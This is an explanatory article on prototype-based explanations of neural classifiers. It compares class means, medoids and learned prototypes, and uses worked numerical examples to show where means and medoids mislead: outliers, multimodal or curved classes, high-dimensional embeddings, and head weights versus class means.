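# Prototype explanations for neural classifiers: class means, medoids and learned prototypes that follow the data manifold

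## What a prototype explanation is

A prototype explanation shows what a machine-learning model treats as a class by giving one or a few representative examples of it. For instance, a model that sorts bird photographs by species might come with a few pictures of each species, and a person can look at the sparrow pictures to see what the model treats as a sparrow. Prototypes are one kind of example-based explanation, in which the explanation is itself a piece of data. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys these methods and argues that they suit people because people learn and reason from examples. Some of the methods explain a single prediction by retrieving the training cases most similar to the input, or the nearest case on which the model's answer would change. Prototypes usually describe a whole class, though people also use them to justify one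 decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), also a survey, phrases such a justification as "you were classified like these cases".

### From an image to a class score

A neural network receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. Most of the network's layers form the encoder, which turns this list into a vector called the embedding. The last layer, the linear head, computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

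Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, write this out for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The filters produce a grid of $R$ local vectors $h_1, \dots, h_R$, one for each region of the picture. Averaging them gives the embedding $z$, and the head multiplies $z$ by a weight vector $c_j$ for each class $j$:

$$z = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r, \qquad y_j = z \cdot c_j .$$

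Real embeddings are long (those from DINOv3, a recent image encoder from Meta, have 4,096 numbers), but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph has the embedding (2, 1, 6), and the head's weights are (3, 1, 1) for "sparrow" and (1, 2, 1) for "gull". The sparrow score is 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 and the gull score is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10, so the network classifies the photograph as a sparrow. Most heads also add a constant to each score, which this example omits.

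### Means, medoids and learned prototypes

The encoder maps each training photograph of a sparrow to a point in the embedding space, and together these points form a cloud. A prototype is a vector or training example that represents all or part of such a cloud in an explanation.

The simplest choice is the class mean, also called the centroid. For a class $k$ with $n_k$ training examples and embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_{n_k}$, it is the average

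$$m_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} z_i .$$

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) defines a class's prototype as the mean of its embeddings and uses "centroid" as a synonym. This mean is easy to compute, but generally no training photograph has exactly that embedding. Showing the prototype to a person therefore requires either finding the nearest real example or training a decoder, a second network that turns the mean vector into a picture.

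The medoid avoids this difficulty because it has to be a member of the class. It is the example with the smallest total distance to the others, a definition that *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (2020) gives for any measure of dissimilarity $d$:

$$\operatorname{medoid}(k) = \arg\min_{z_j \in \text{class } k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} d(z_i, z_j).$$

If a class has four embeddings in the plane, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), their mean is (1.25, 1.25), which is not one of the four. The medoid is the embedding with the smallest total distance to the others. Here it is (1, 1), with a total of about 7.7, compared with about 9.4 for (0, 0) and about 12.8 for each of the other two. Finding the medoid exactly can require measuring the distance between every pair, and a class of 1,000 examples has 499,500 pairs.

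Mean and medoid are closer relatives than the two formulas suggest. For any candidate vector $v$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \lVert z_i - v\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \lVert z_i - m_k\rVert^2 + n_k\lVert v - m_k\rVert^2 ,$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when $v$ equals the mean. With squared distances, then, the mean is the best representative among all points of the space, and the medoid is simply the training example nearest to it. With plain distances the medoid can be a different example.

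A learned prototype comes from training rather than from a formula. It starts as an arbitrary vector, which an optimiser gradually adjusts to reduce a loss, a number that measures, for instance, how many mistakes the classifier makes or how far the prototype lies from the nearest real example. The result depends on the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) remark in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that the word "prototype" is overloaded for this reason. They use it for a vector very close or identical to a training example. Researchers in few-shot learning, where a model learns a new class from a handful of examples, use it for the mean of those examples and do not require that it can be visualised.

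### Outside the model or inside it

Prototype explanations can be "post-hoc" or "ante-hoc" (also called "interpretable by design"). In the post-hoc kind, a researcher extracts prototypes that summarise a trained model without changing its weights. In the ante-hoc kind, prototypes are part of the network, which compares each input with them when making a prediction. *DGPExplainer* (2026), a method for networks that process changing graphs, and Poché and colleagues both make this distinction.

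We can distinguish a prototype that the network computes with from one that only summarizes by deleting it and running the model again. Predictions can change only if the network computes with the prototype.

A post-hoc prototype supports only the limited claim that the encoder places the selected examples at the centre of the class, given a particular statistic and distance. A different statistic may select a different image for the same model. *DGPExplainer* warns that extracted prototypes may be artefacts of the extraction method and may not reflect how the model decides. Li and colleagues object to post-hoc explanation in general because it may be easy to produce several conflicting but convincing explanations of one classification, none of which is the real reason for it.

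Their own network supports the stronger claim that a prediction follows from closeness to the prototypes, because its last layer works from the squared distance between the embedding and each prototype. They write that the explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes". Even so, a reader may not learn what makes an input close to a prototype. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of networks that match parts of an image to prototypes, lists as an open problem that people often cannot tell why a given patch matches a given prototype.

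Boubekki and Clemmensen defend explaining a network after it has been trained. They argue that training prototypes along with the network complicates training and may reduce accuracy, and that what people learn from the resulting network may not apply to the ordinary classifier it was meant to explain or replace, because the two networks differ. A developer whose model is already in use therefore has to choose between explaining that model approximately and training a different one that can be explained more directly.

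The two jobs are easy to confuse partly because one vector can serve as both classifier and summary. Avidan and colleagues take pretrained encoders, compute the class means, rescale each to length one, and classify an input by its dot product with each mean. The class means are then the classifier. If the network instead keeps its trained linear head, and the training examples nearest to the same means are shown alongside it, the means serve as a summary, which may or may not agree with what the head does.

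### What is typical and what decides

There is a further distinction, between explaining the data and explaining the model. Someone can choose a perfectly good prototype of a sparrow without any neural network, by comparing the photographs pixel by pixel and taking the medoid. The result tells people about the collection of photographs. Poché and colleagues note that most methods for selecting prototypes do not rely on the model at all, and that distances between raw inputs bring little information about a model's inner workings. Distances between the vectors in its last hidden layer do take the model into account, since training shaped those vectors. (A prototype of the data can still help to examine a model. An auditor can feed it in and see whether the model gets even the typical cases wrong.)

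Even in the embedding space, two class means can differ in a feature that does not affect the network's choice between those classes. In the sparrow and gull example, the third entry of the embedding, the 6, added the same amount to both scores because the head gives it a weight of 1 for either class. If this entry were near 6 for every sparrow in the training set and near 0 for every gull, it would be the most striking difference between the two class means, but it would have no influence on which of the two classes the network chooses.

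A prototype shows all the properties of an example at once, without marking which ones the model responds to. People looking at pictures can therefore misjudge why two examples are similar to the model. Poché and colleagues give the case of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may suppose that the colour makes them similar when the model responds to the shape.

### The manifold hypothesis

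Much of the argument about prototypes depends on the shape the embeddings form. The usual assumption is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data occupy only a thin, usually curved part of the high-dimensional space that contains them.

Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, analysed greyscale photographs of a car taken every five degrees around a full circle. Each photograph has 384 × 288 pixels, so it is a point in a 110,592-dimensional space, but only the camera angle changes between photographs. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Twenty directions accounted for 91.5% of the variation. Plotted along the first three, the photographs lay around a bent, somewhat irregular loop, at roughly equal intervals and in order of camera angle.

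That loop is a manifold, a set that looks flat from close up, as a short piece of a curve looks like a straight line. A single number, the angle, fixes a position on it. The straight line between the front and rear views of the car cuts across the inside of the loop, where there are no photographs, and its midpoint is a blend of the two pictures, like a double exposure. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes more generally that mixing two images pixel by pixel tends to give noisy or implausible results, while moving along the manifold gives valid images throughout. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest route that stays on the manifold. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the front and rear views would be 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the circle.

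When data has several classes, it is natural to picture the data manifold as several separate pieces. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, build test data from photographs of 20 rotating objects, varying the viewing angle and the size and tilt of the image. They model each object as a separate, connected, three-dimensional piece in a space of 4,096 pixel values. The structure of ordinary photographs is less clear. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, cite evidence that many image collections fit a union of disconnected manifolds better than a single one, but they also say that the validity of the hypothesis is still debated. Even researchers who use the hypothesis apply the word "manifold" loosely, to sets that may not be smooth or have the same dimension everywhere.

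So far we have discussed images, but prototypes are points in the embedding space. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a map cannot raise the dimension of the data if it increases the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Nearly all standard network layers meet this condition. If the photographs of the car lie on a one-dimensional loop, their embeddings are therefore at most one-dimensional too, however many entries each embedding has. The theorem does not determine how sharply the encoder bends or folds the loop. The dimension is also hard to measure, since the usual estimators show it rising in the early layers, which the theorem rules out.

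### The charge against means and medoids

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) make the criticism discussed in the following sections. They study agents that learn by trial and error to drive a simulated car or play the video game Pong. Like an image classifier, such an agent has an encoder, which turns the current state of the game into an embedding, and a linear layer, which turns the embedding into an action. The "classes" are therefore actions such as braking or accelerating, and a prototype of braking is a situation in which the agent typically brakes.

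Vamshi and Yang call the class mean and the medoid naive ways to choose a prototype, for three reasons. First, a few outliers can shift the result away from the bulk of the class. Second, both methods are insensitive to multiple modes, or separate clusters, within a class. An agent may brake before a bend and also after a skid, and one central point does not show that there are two kinds of braking. Third, the methods often yield prototypes that are "statistically central but semantically uninformative", meaning that they lie in the middle of the class but tell a person little about what the class is. Vamshi and Yang attribute all three faults to a failure to capture the geometry of the embeddings. Their own method selects prototypes using small, locally flat patches of the manifold.

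## Where class means and medoids fall short

Vamshi and Yang raise their objections in a paragraph motivating their own method, and none of their experiments tests whether means and medoids explain an agent badly. The examples below use small sets of numbers to illustrate when each objection holds. For simplicity, each number is the one-dimensional embedding of one training example.

### Outliers

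Suppose a class has five examples, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40. Their mean is 10, which is not close to any of them. The medoid is 3, because it has the smallest total distance to the others (41, compared with 42 for both 2 and 4). If the last example were at 4,000 instead of 40, the mean would be 802 and the medoid would still be 3.

This stability depends on using plain distance. Many programs use squared distance instead, which makes the medoid the example nearest the mean. Here the outlier then moves the medoid from 3 to 4, at the edge of the main group, because the total squared distance is 1,310 for 4 and 1,375 for 3.

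A second outlier can make the medoid itself an outlier. With a sixth example at 190, the mean is 40, so the medoid under squared distance is the outlier at 40. Under plain distance, 3 and 4 tie for medoid.

Under squared distance, the medoid of a set is the member nearest the mean. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (2022), a study of how to draw US electoral districts, uses this fact to avoid comparing every pair of 200,000 possible maps, which would require about 20 billion distances. It averages the maps and picks the one nearest the average. Some developers likewise explain a class by showing its medoid, the training image nearest the class mean. Outliers affect which image is chosen because they shift the mean.

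The breakdown point measures resistance to outliers. It is the smallest fraction of a sample that must be corrupted to move the result arbitrarily far. The generalized median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and it need not be a data point. In *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025) proved that its breakdown point is at least one half for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Squared distance violates this inequality, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going through 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2. With squared distance in a continuous space, one corrupted example is enough to move the generalized median arbitrarily far. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025)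 disputes the exact breakdown point that earlier papers gave for finite samples, but its own figure also approaches one half as the sample grows.

A similar argument covers the medoid. Let a class have $g$ ordinary examples, no two of them more than $\Delta$ apart, and a smaller number $k$ of outliers. Compare an outlier with an ordinary example at distance $D$ from it. Choosing the ordinary example saves at least $g(D - 2\Delta)$ on the distances to ordinary examples and adds at most $kD$ on the distances to outliers. The outlier can therefore be the medoid only if

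$$D \le \frac{2g}{g-k}\,\Delta .$$

With 90 ordinary examples and 10 outliers, the limit is 2.25 times the width of the main group. A very distant outlier cannot be the medoid under plain distance.

To compare the two distances, Nienkötter and colleagues also generated 21 similar rankings of seven items, replaced some of them with very different rankings, and searched all possible rankings for the one with the smallest total distance to the set. The plain-distance result was usually identical to the original one with up to eight replacements, whereas the squared-distance error grew in proportion to the number of replacements. *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids* (2023) compares several kinds of centre on one data set and likewise finds the medoid less sensitive to outliers than the mean.

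How much outliers distort a neural network's class means depends mostly on the size of the class. One outlier at distance $D$ from the other examples shifts the mean of $n$ examples by $D/n$. In a class of 1,000 photographs, an outlier ten times as far from the centre as a typical example moves the mean by about a hundredth of that typical distance, which is too little to notice. In a class of five, it moves the mean by twice the typical distance. Mislabelled examples can be a problem in large classes too, because their effects add up instead of cancelling. If 5% of the "sparrows" are really gulls, the class mean lies about 5% of the way from the mean of the real sparrows to the mean of the gulls.

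### Several groups in one class

A class might have two groups of examples, one at −11, −10 and −9 and the other at 9, 10 and 11. The mean is 0, nine units from the nearest example. The medoid is either −9 or 9, which tie under both plain and squared distance. The plain distances to the other examples add up to 60 from 9, 62 from 10 and 66 from 11.

The medoid here, 9, is a real example but an odd choice. The most typical member of the right-hand group is 10, and 9 is the medoid only because it is closer to the left-hand group. A person shown the 9 sees a slightly unusual member of one group and no sign that the other exists.

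The problem remains when the groups are unequal in size. For points on a line, the medoid is the median. If a class has 60 examples on the left and 100 on the right, the median of all 160 falls between the 20th and 21st members of the larger group, counting from the side that faces the smaller one. In a high-dimensional embedding space, the medoid shifts this way only along the direction between the groups, so it may look ordinary in every other respect.

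Groups of this kind do occur in trained networks. *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis* (2022), which deals with networks that classify recordings of breathing, describes an ideal in which the embeddings form exactly one group per class. With real data, according to the paper, noise and other causes can produce more groups than classes, and outliers are common. The paper's method therefore takes a prototype from the centre of each group and adds examples, called criticisms, from near the outliers.

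This objection applies to any method that shows only one prototype per class. If a class has two separate groups, no single example can show both. In its main form, Vamshi and Yang's method also yields one prototype per action, so it would leave out one of two kinds of braking. The obvious remedy is to show several prototypes for each class.

### Curved classes

Even a class that forms one connected piece can have no examples near its mean. If the embeddings lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the mean is the centre of the circle, at distance 1 from every example. The choice of medoid is arbitrary, because by symmetry every point on the circle has the same average distance to the rest, about 1.27. Which one the program returns depends on rounding errors or the order of the files.

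An open curve is easier. Suppose the class fills an arc that extends by an angle $\alpha$ to either side of its midpoint. The mean lies on the line from the centre of the circle to that midpoint, at a distance from the centre of

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ in radians. For a quarter circle this is about 0.90, so the mean is only 0.10 away from the arc. For a half circle the gap is 0.36, and for a full circle it is 1. Whether the mean is a fair stand-in for a real example therefore depends on how far the class bends.

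On the half circle, the medoid is the midpoint of the arc, with an average straight-line distance of about 0.75 to the other points, compared with 1.27 for either end. A person would probably choose the same point. The midpoint's advantage disappears as the arc closes. On an arc of 350 degrees, the average squared distance is 1.94 for the midpoint and 2.06 for the ends, so a few unevenly spaced examples could reverse the order. The car photographs of Whiteley and colleagues form a loop, so their medoid would be a more or less arbitrary view of the car. Means and medoids can also use distances along the curve, but all points on a perfect circle would still tie.

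In an early demonstration with real images, Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán (2014), in *The Laplacian K-Modes Algorithm for Clustering*, averaged seven images of a handwritten 1 rotated to different angles. Rotation traces a curve through the space of pixel values, but the average blends all the orientations and is not a valid image of a 1.

Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán then applied k-means, without labels, to 200 images of each digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. K-means divides data into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each example to the nearest group mean and recomputing the means. With ten groups, some of the means were blurry blends of different digits or different styles of handwriting. They infer that these means lie between branches of the data manifold, where real images are scarce.

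The experiment is only indirect evidence about class means in a neural network. It used pixel values instead of an encoder's output, and its groups were not classes. In the best of 20 runs, the groups matched the true digits for only 58.2% of the images. A group that contains both 4s and 9s will have a blurry mean regardless of the shape of either class.

The alternative that Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán propose is to represent each group by a mode, a point where the examples are locally densest. In its simplest form, their measure of density at a point $c$ is

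$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how near an example must be to count. For the six numbers in two groups and a bandwidth of 1, the density has peaks at −10 and 10, the middles of the groups, where the medoid was 9 or −9. A very large bandwidth gives the mean, and as the bandwidth shrinks to zero the result approaches a single data point, as in a medoid method.

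They also criticise medoids for a reason that Vamshi and Yang do not list. A real image often has peculiarities, such as an unusual stroke, so even a central one may represent its neighbours badly. A mode with a moderate bandwidth averages over similar images and removes such peculiarities without blending different digits. But density is hard to estimate when there are hundreds of pixels and few images. Mean-shift, an older method that searches for density peaks, mostly found peaks that consisted of a few strange images.

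### High-dimensional embeddings

Even a class that forms one round cloud, with no outliers, can have an empty centre if the embedding space has many dimensions. Write each embedding as $z_i = \mu + e_i$, where $\mu$ is the true centre of the class and the residual $e_i$ is whatever is particular to that example. Suppose the residuals are independent, average to zero and have mean squared length $r^2$. Then

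$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_i - \mu\rVert^2 = r^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 = 2r^2 ,$$

because the product $e_i \cdot e_j$ averages to zero. These averages are the same in any number of dimensions. What changes is how closely individual examples follow them. In one dimension, some residuals are near zero and others are large. If the residuals spread over thousands of directions, the variations largely cancel, and nearly every example is about $r$ from the centre and about $1.41r$ from every other example.

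*GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, analyses a Gaussian cloud in which each residual's entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In $d$ dimensions, the squared length of a residual has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, as in DINOv3, the squared length is about 4,096 ± 90, so the length is about 64 ± 0.7. Examples therefore fill a thin shell, with none near its centre. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports a simulation of 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. None was below 20 and most were around 25, close to the predicted $\sqrt{2 \times 300} \approx 24.5$. The same factor of $\sqrt{2}$ appears in *A Probabilistic $\ell_1$ Method for Clustering High Dimensional Data* (2015), which notes that random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are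 about 1.41 apart.

The mean of such a class is closer to every example than the examples are to one another, but it resembles none of them. A photograph with exactly that embedding would have to be average in thousands of ways at once.

The medoid is a problem because many examples are almost equally central. Under squared distance, the medoid is the example nearest the mean. Among 1,000 Gaussian examples in 4,096 dimensions, it is typically about 62 from the centre, compared with 64 for a random example. Its distance to another example is about 89, compared with 90.5, a difference of less than 2%. *Prediction hubs* points out that when distances are this similar, a little noise is likely to change which points are closest. Retraining the encoder or leaving out part of the data could therefore change the medoid without any real change in the class.

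Counting neighbours can make the medoid look more special than it is. A point slightly nearer the mean than the rest becomes a hub, meaning the nearest neighbour of many other points, even though it is still far from all of them. According to *GICDM*, removing the hubs only turns the next most central points into hubs.

Electoral maps are an example with real constraints. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* describes each map of North Carolina by recording, for every pair of some 2,700 voting areas, whether the two share a district. Three runs from different starting points each generated 200,000 maps. The three average maps were very close together, less than 130 apart on the paper's scale, but every generated map was more than 100,000 away from all three. The generated maps nearest the average differed visibly between runs. The runs led to similar maps only after a further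 search, which rejected any new map that wasn't closer to the average.

The average of the generated maps is not a valid map, since it may place two areas in the same district 40% of the time. It was still a useful reference point. Two maps widely regarded as gerrymandered were farther from the average than 99% of the generated maps, while one that retired judges had drawn was much closer. A class mean could also help find unusual members of a class, even when it can't be shown as an example.

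Real embeddings do not usually vary equally in all directions, and this weakens the argument. For a Gaussian cloud with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along its main directions, the spread of the squared residuals relative to their mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

$D$ acts as an effective dimension. If all 4,096 variances are equal, $D$ is 4,096 and the relative spread is about 2%. If 20 directions share all the variance equally, $D$ is 20 and the spread is about 32%. The medoid of 1,000 examples is then about half as far from the centre as a typical example. The manifold hypothesis suggests that embeddings are often closer to this second case. None of this matters unless the distance $r$ is also large compared with the distance between classes. If a class is very tight, the linear head gives all its examples nearly the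 same scores, so any of them will do as a prototype.

### Feeding averages of digits to a trained network

Most of these arguments concern where an average lies. Mankovich, King and colleagues (2022), in *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS*, also tested how a trained network classifies an average. They mixed 20 MNIST images of the digit 1 with 0 to 19 images of the digit 9. For each mixture, they computed three kinds of average and classified each with a three-layer network that had 97% test accuracy.

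The flag mean, flag median and $\ell_2$-median differ from the class mean in that they treat each image as a line through the origin of the 784-dimensional pixel space, which removes the effect of overall brightness. The flag mean is the line that minimises the sum of the squared sines of its angles to the image lines. The flag median minimises the sum of the sines, and the $\ell_2$-median minimises the sum of the angles.

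With nine 9s among the 29 images, the network no longer classified the flag mean or the $\ell_2$-median as a 1. It still classified the flag median correctly with ten and eleven 9s. The most common wrong answer was 8. Mankovich and colleagues suggest that the 1s lean at different angles, so their average looks like a fuzzy 8, especially when some 9s are included. With fifteen or more 9s, the network classified the $\ell_2$-median as a 7. The network can therefore classify an average of two digits as a third digit, and a person shown that average as the prototype of a 1 would be misled.

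The test is weak evidence about outliers because nine images out of 29 are nearly a third of the set, which is closer to a second group than to a few stray examples. It also covers only one network and one pair of digits. An artificial data set with 180 similar items and 20 random ones is a better model of ordinary contamination. On that set, the flag median was 0.0017 from the true centre, the $\ell_2$-median 0.0022 and the flag mean 0.0128.

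Nienkötter and colleagues cite the flag median's advantage over the flag mean as an instance of their general result about squared distance. The $\ell_2$-median complicates this account, because it also avoids squaring and yet failed on the digits as early as the flag mean. The theorem allows such a failure, because it limits how far a median can move, and a small move can still cross the boundary between two digits. Moreover, no average of lines can move arbitrarily far, because two lines are at most 90 degrees apart.

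### Which objections hold

Outliers distort the class mean when a class is small or has many mislabelled examples of the same kind. They distort the medoid mainly when it is chosen by squared distance. If a class contains several groups, neither the mean nor the medoid represents it well. The medoid can be the more misleading of the two because it is a real photograph and looks trustworthy, whereas a blurry mean looks wrong.

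The phrase "statistically central but semantically uninformative" fits the mean of any class that bends sharply, splits into groups or varies in very many independent ways. It fits the medoid less well. A medoid is always a real member of the class, and in a compact class of low effective dimension, or one that follows an open curve, it is a reasonable example to show. On a closed loop or in a diffuse high-dimensional cloud, it is a nearly arbitrary member, so readers can infer little from its selection.

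Geometry cannot show whether people learn less from a medoid than from some other example. Vamshi and Yang's user study did not test this either, because it compared their prototypes only with ones that people had chosen and with no explanation. Their simulations suggest that a class mean that would make a poor picture can evidently still work well as part of a decision rule. They used class means in two tasks, as prototypes inside a network that chooses actions by similarity to them. In Humanoid Standup, where a simulated body has to get to its feet, the network earned an average reward of 74,980 with class means and 75,113 with their own prototypes. In Acrobot, where it has to swing up a two-part pendulum, the rewards were −84.67 and −83.12. Both differences are smaller than the reported margins of error.

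## What class means show about the decision rule

A class mean can make a poor picture and still work well in a decision rule. This is less surprising given that comparing distances to class means is the same calculation as comparing the scores of a linear head.

### The nearest-mean rule as a linear head

The nearest-mean rule gives an input the class whose mean is closest to its embedding $z$. Expanding the squared distance to the mean $m_k$ gives

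$$\lVert z - m_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,z\cdot m_k + \lVert m_k\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which distance is smallest. Dropping it and dividing by −2 leaves the score

$$s_k(z) = z\cdot m_k - \tfrac12\lVert m_k\rVert^2 ,$$

and the class with the nearest mean is the one with the highest score. This is a linear head whose weights are the entries of the class mean, with a constant added for each class. Suppose class A has the mean (4, 0) and class B the mean (0, 2). The embedding (3, 2) scores 12 − 8 = 4 for A and 4 − 2 = 2 for B. Its squared distances to the two means are 5 and 9, so both calculations choose A.

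Avidan and colleagues use a similar classifier, which takes dot products with class means rescaled to length one. It omits the constant and in effect compares angles instead of distances. The two rules agree whenever all the means are equally long, but otherwise they can differ. For example, the embedding (2, 1.5) is nearer to the mean of B but has a larger dot product with the rescaled mean of A.

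Different weights can also produce identical decisions. Adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same amount to every score and leaves their order unchanged. Using the class means as weights therefore gives the same decisions as using the centred means, which are the class means minus their overall average.

The class means would fully describe a network's last layer if its trained head had these weights and constants, but training often produces different ones.

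### A feature that the means hide

Suppose a network separates gulls from sparrows using an embedding with two entries, the brightness of the plumage and the brightness of the background, both measured relative to the average photograph. The class mean is (1, 0) for gulls and (−1, 0) for sparrows, because gulls are paler but the backgrounds are equally bright on average. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, because strong sunlight brightens the bird and the background together.

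The nearest-mean rule ignores the background and labels a photograph "gull" whenever plumage brightness is above 0. Gulls' average brightness is one standard deviation above that threshold, so the rule labels about 84% of photographs correctly.

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, gives the best rule for this case. It multiplies the difference between the means by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together within a class:

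$$w \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1}(m_{\text{gull}} - m_{\text{sparrow}}) = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rule subtracts 0.8 times the brightness of the background from the brightness of the plumage, which corrects for the light. The result still averages 1 for gulls and −1 for sparrows, but its variance is only 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, so each class average is 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

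The plumage in a photograph at (0.3, 1.5) is slightly brighter than average, so the nearest-mean rule classifies the bird as a gull. The better rule gives a score of 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 and classifies it as a sparrow, since a sparrow in bright sun would look like this.

A well-trained head would have weights close to (1, −0.8), so darkening the background can change the network's classification. A sparrow at (−0.5, 0) scores −0.5, but with a background of −1 it scores 0.3 and is classified as a gull. A person who compared the two class means, or two photographs near them, would see a pale bird and a dark bird in the same light and would probably conclude that the background is irrelevant.

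In the sparrow and gull embeddings at the start of this reference, one entry could differ greatly between the class means without affecting which class the model chooses. In this example, the background affects the choice even though it is the same in both class means. Comparing class means can therefore suggest a feature that the model does not use and miss one that it does.

### Weights and patterns

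Neuroscientists face the reverse problem. They train linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing or imagining, and many then read the classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this can be badly wrong. They call the weights a filter, which specifies how to extract a signal from the recording channels, and distinguish it from an activation pattern, which specifies how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

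One of their examples has the same structure as the gulls and sparrows. The class means differ in only one of two channels, but the best classifier gives the other channel twice as much weight. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the informative channel, 0.04 for the other channel and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

Haufe and colleagues also prove a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. For a single extracted signal it reduces to

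$$a \;\propto\; \Sigma_x\, w ,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with the classes pooled. Pooling gulls and sparrows raises the variance of the plumage from 1 to 2, because the class means differ there, and leaves the other entries unchanged. The formula then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.36\\ 0\end{pmatrix},$$

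which is the direction of the difference between the class means. Class means thus show the pattern, and the head applies the filter. Filters and patterns generally have the same direction only if the features are uncorrelated.

Haufe and colleagues recommend patterns because they want to learn about the brain. In their most drastic example, a surgeon who relied on classifier weights might cut the wrong tissue. Someone who wants to know how a network decides needs the filter instead, but it is easy to misread on its own. The weight of −0.8 might wrongly suggest that gulls usually appear against dark backgrounds. An adequate explanation would include both the fact that gulls are paler and the fact that the network corrects for the light.

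### How far head weights are from the data

Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the difference in a ResNet34, a common convolutional network, which they trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects and animals (STL10) and 200 bird species (CUB-200). They then computed the average cosine between each class's head weights and the embeddings of that class and of the others, and did the same with class means. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

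| Average cosine | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head weights with own class | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Head weights with other classes | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Class mean with own class | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Class mean with other classes | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that the weight vectors in a classifier's head make poor prototypes. They explain that the usual training loss rewards a network for putting each class on the correct side of a boundary, which does not require the embeddings to line up with the weight vector. In a two-dimensional map of CUB-200's twenty sparrow classes, the weight vectors were rarely near their classes.

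However, low cosines do not prove that the head departs from the nearest-mean rule. For example, if two classes have means (5, 1) and (5, −1), the nearest-mean rule depends only on the sign of the second entry, so a head with weights (0, 1) and (0, −1) makes the same decisions. The cosine between each weight vector and its class mean is only 0.20, because the means share a large first entry that does not affect the choice.

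ResNet34's embeddings evidently have a shared component too, since the class means have clearly positive cosines even with other classes. Its effect can be estimated roughly. Let $p$ be a class mean's average cosine with its own class, $q$ its average cosine with the others, and $C$ the number of classes. If the embeddings are about equally long, the classes are evenly spaced and each example's deviation from its class mean is unrelated to the means, then a centred class mean has a cosine of

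$$\sqrt{\,p\,(p-q)\,\frac{C-1}{C}\,}$$

with its own class. This comes to about 0.67 for MNIST, 0.51 for STL10 and 0.65 for CUB-200, compared with 0.48, 0.46 and 0.51 for the head weights. The shared component would then account for more than half of the gap between weights and means in each data set, and for most of it in STL10. The rest may reflect corrections like the one for sunlight.

The size of the shared component can depend on training details that have little to do with what the network has learned. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) study a simplified model in which the embeddings are free to vary. They prove that a stronger penalty on the head's constants moves the class means from being centred on the origin to being at right angles to each other.

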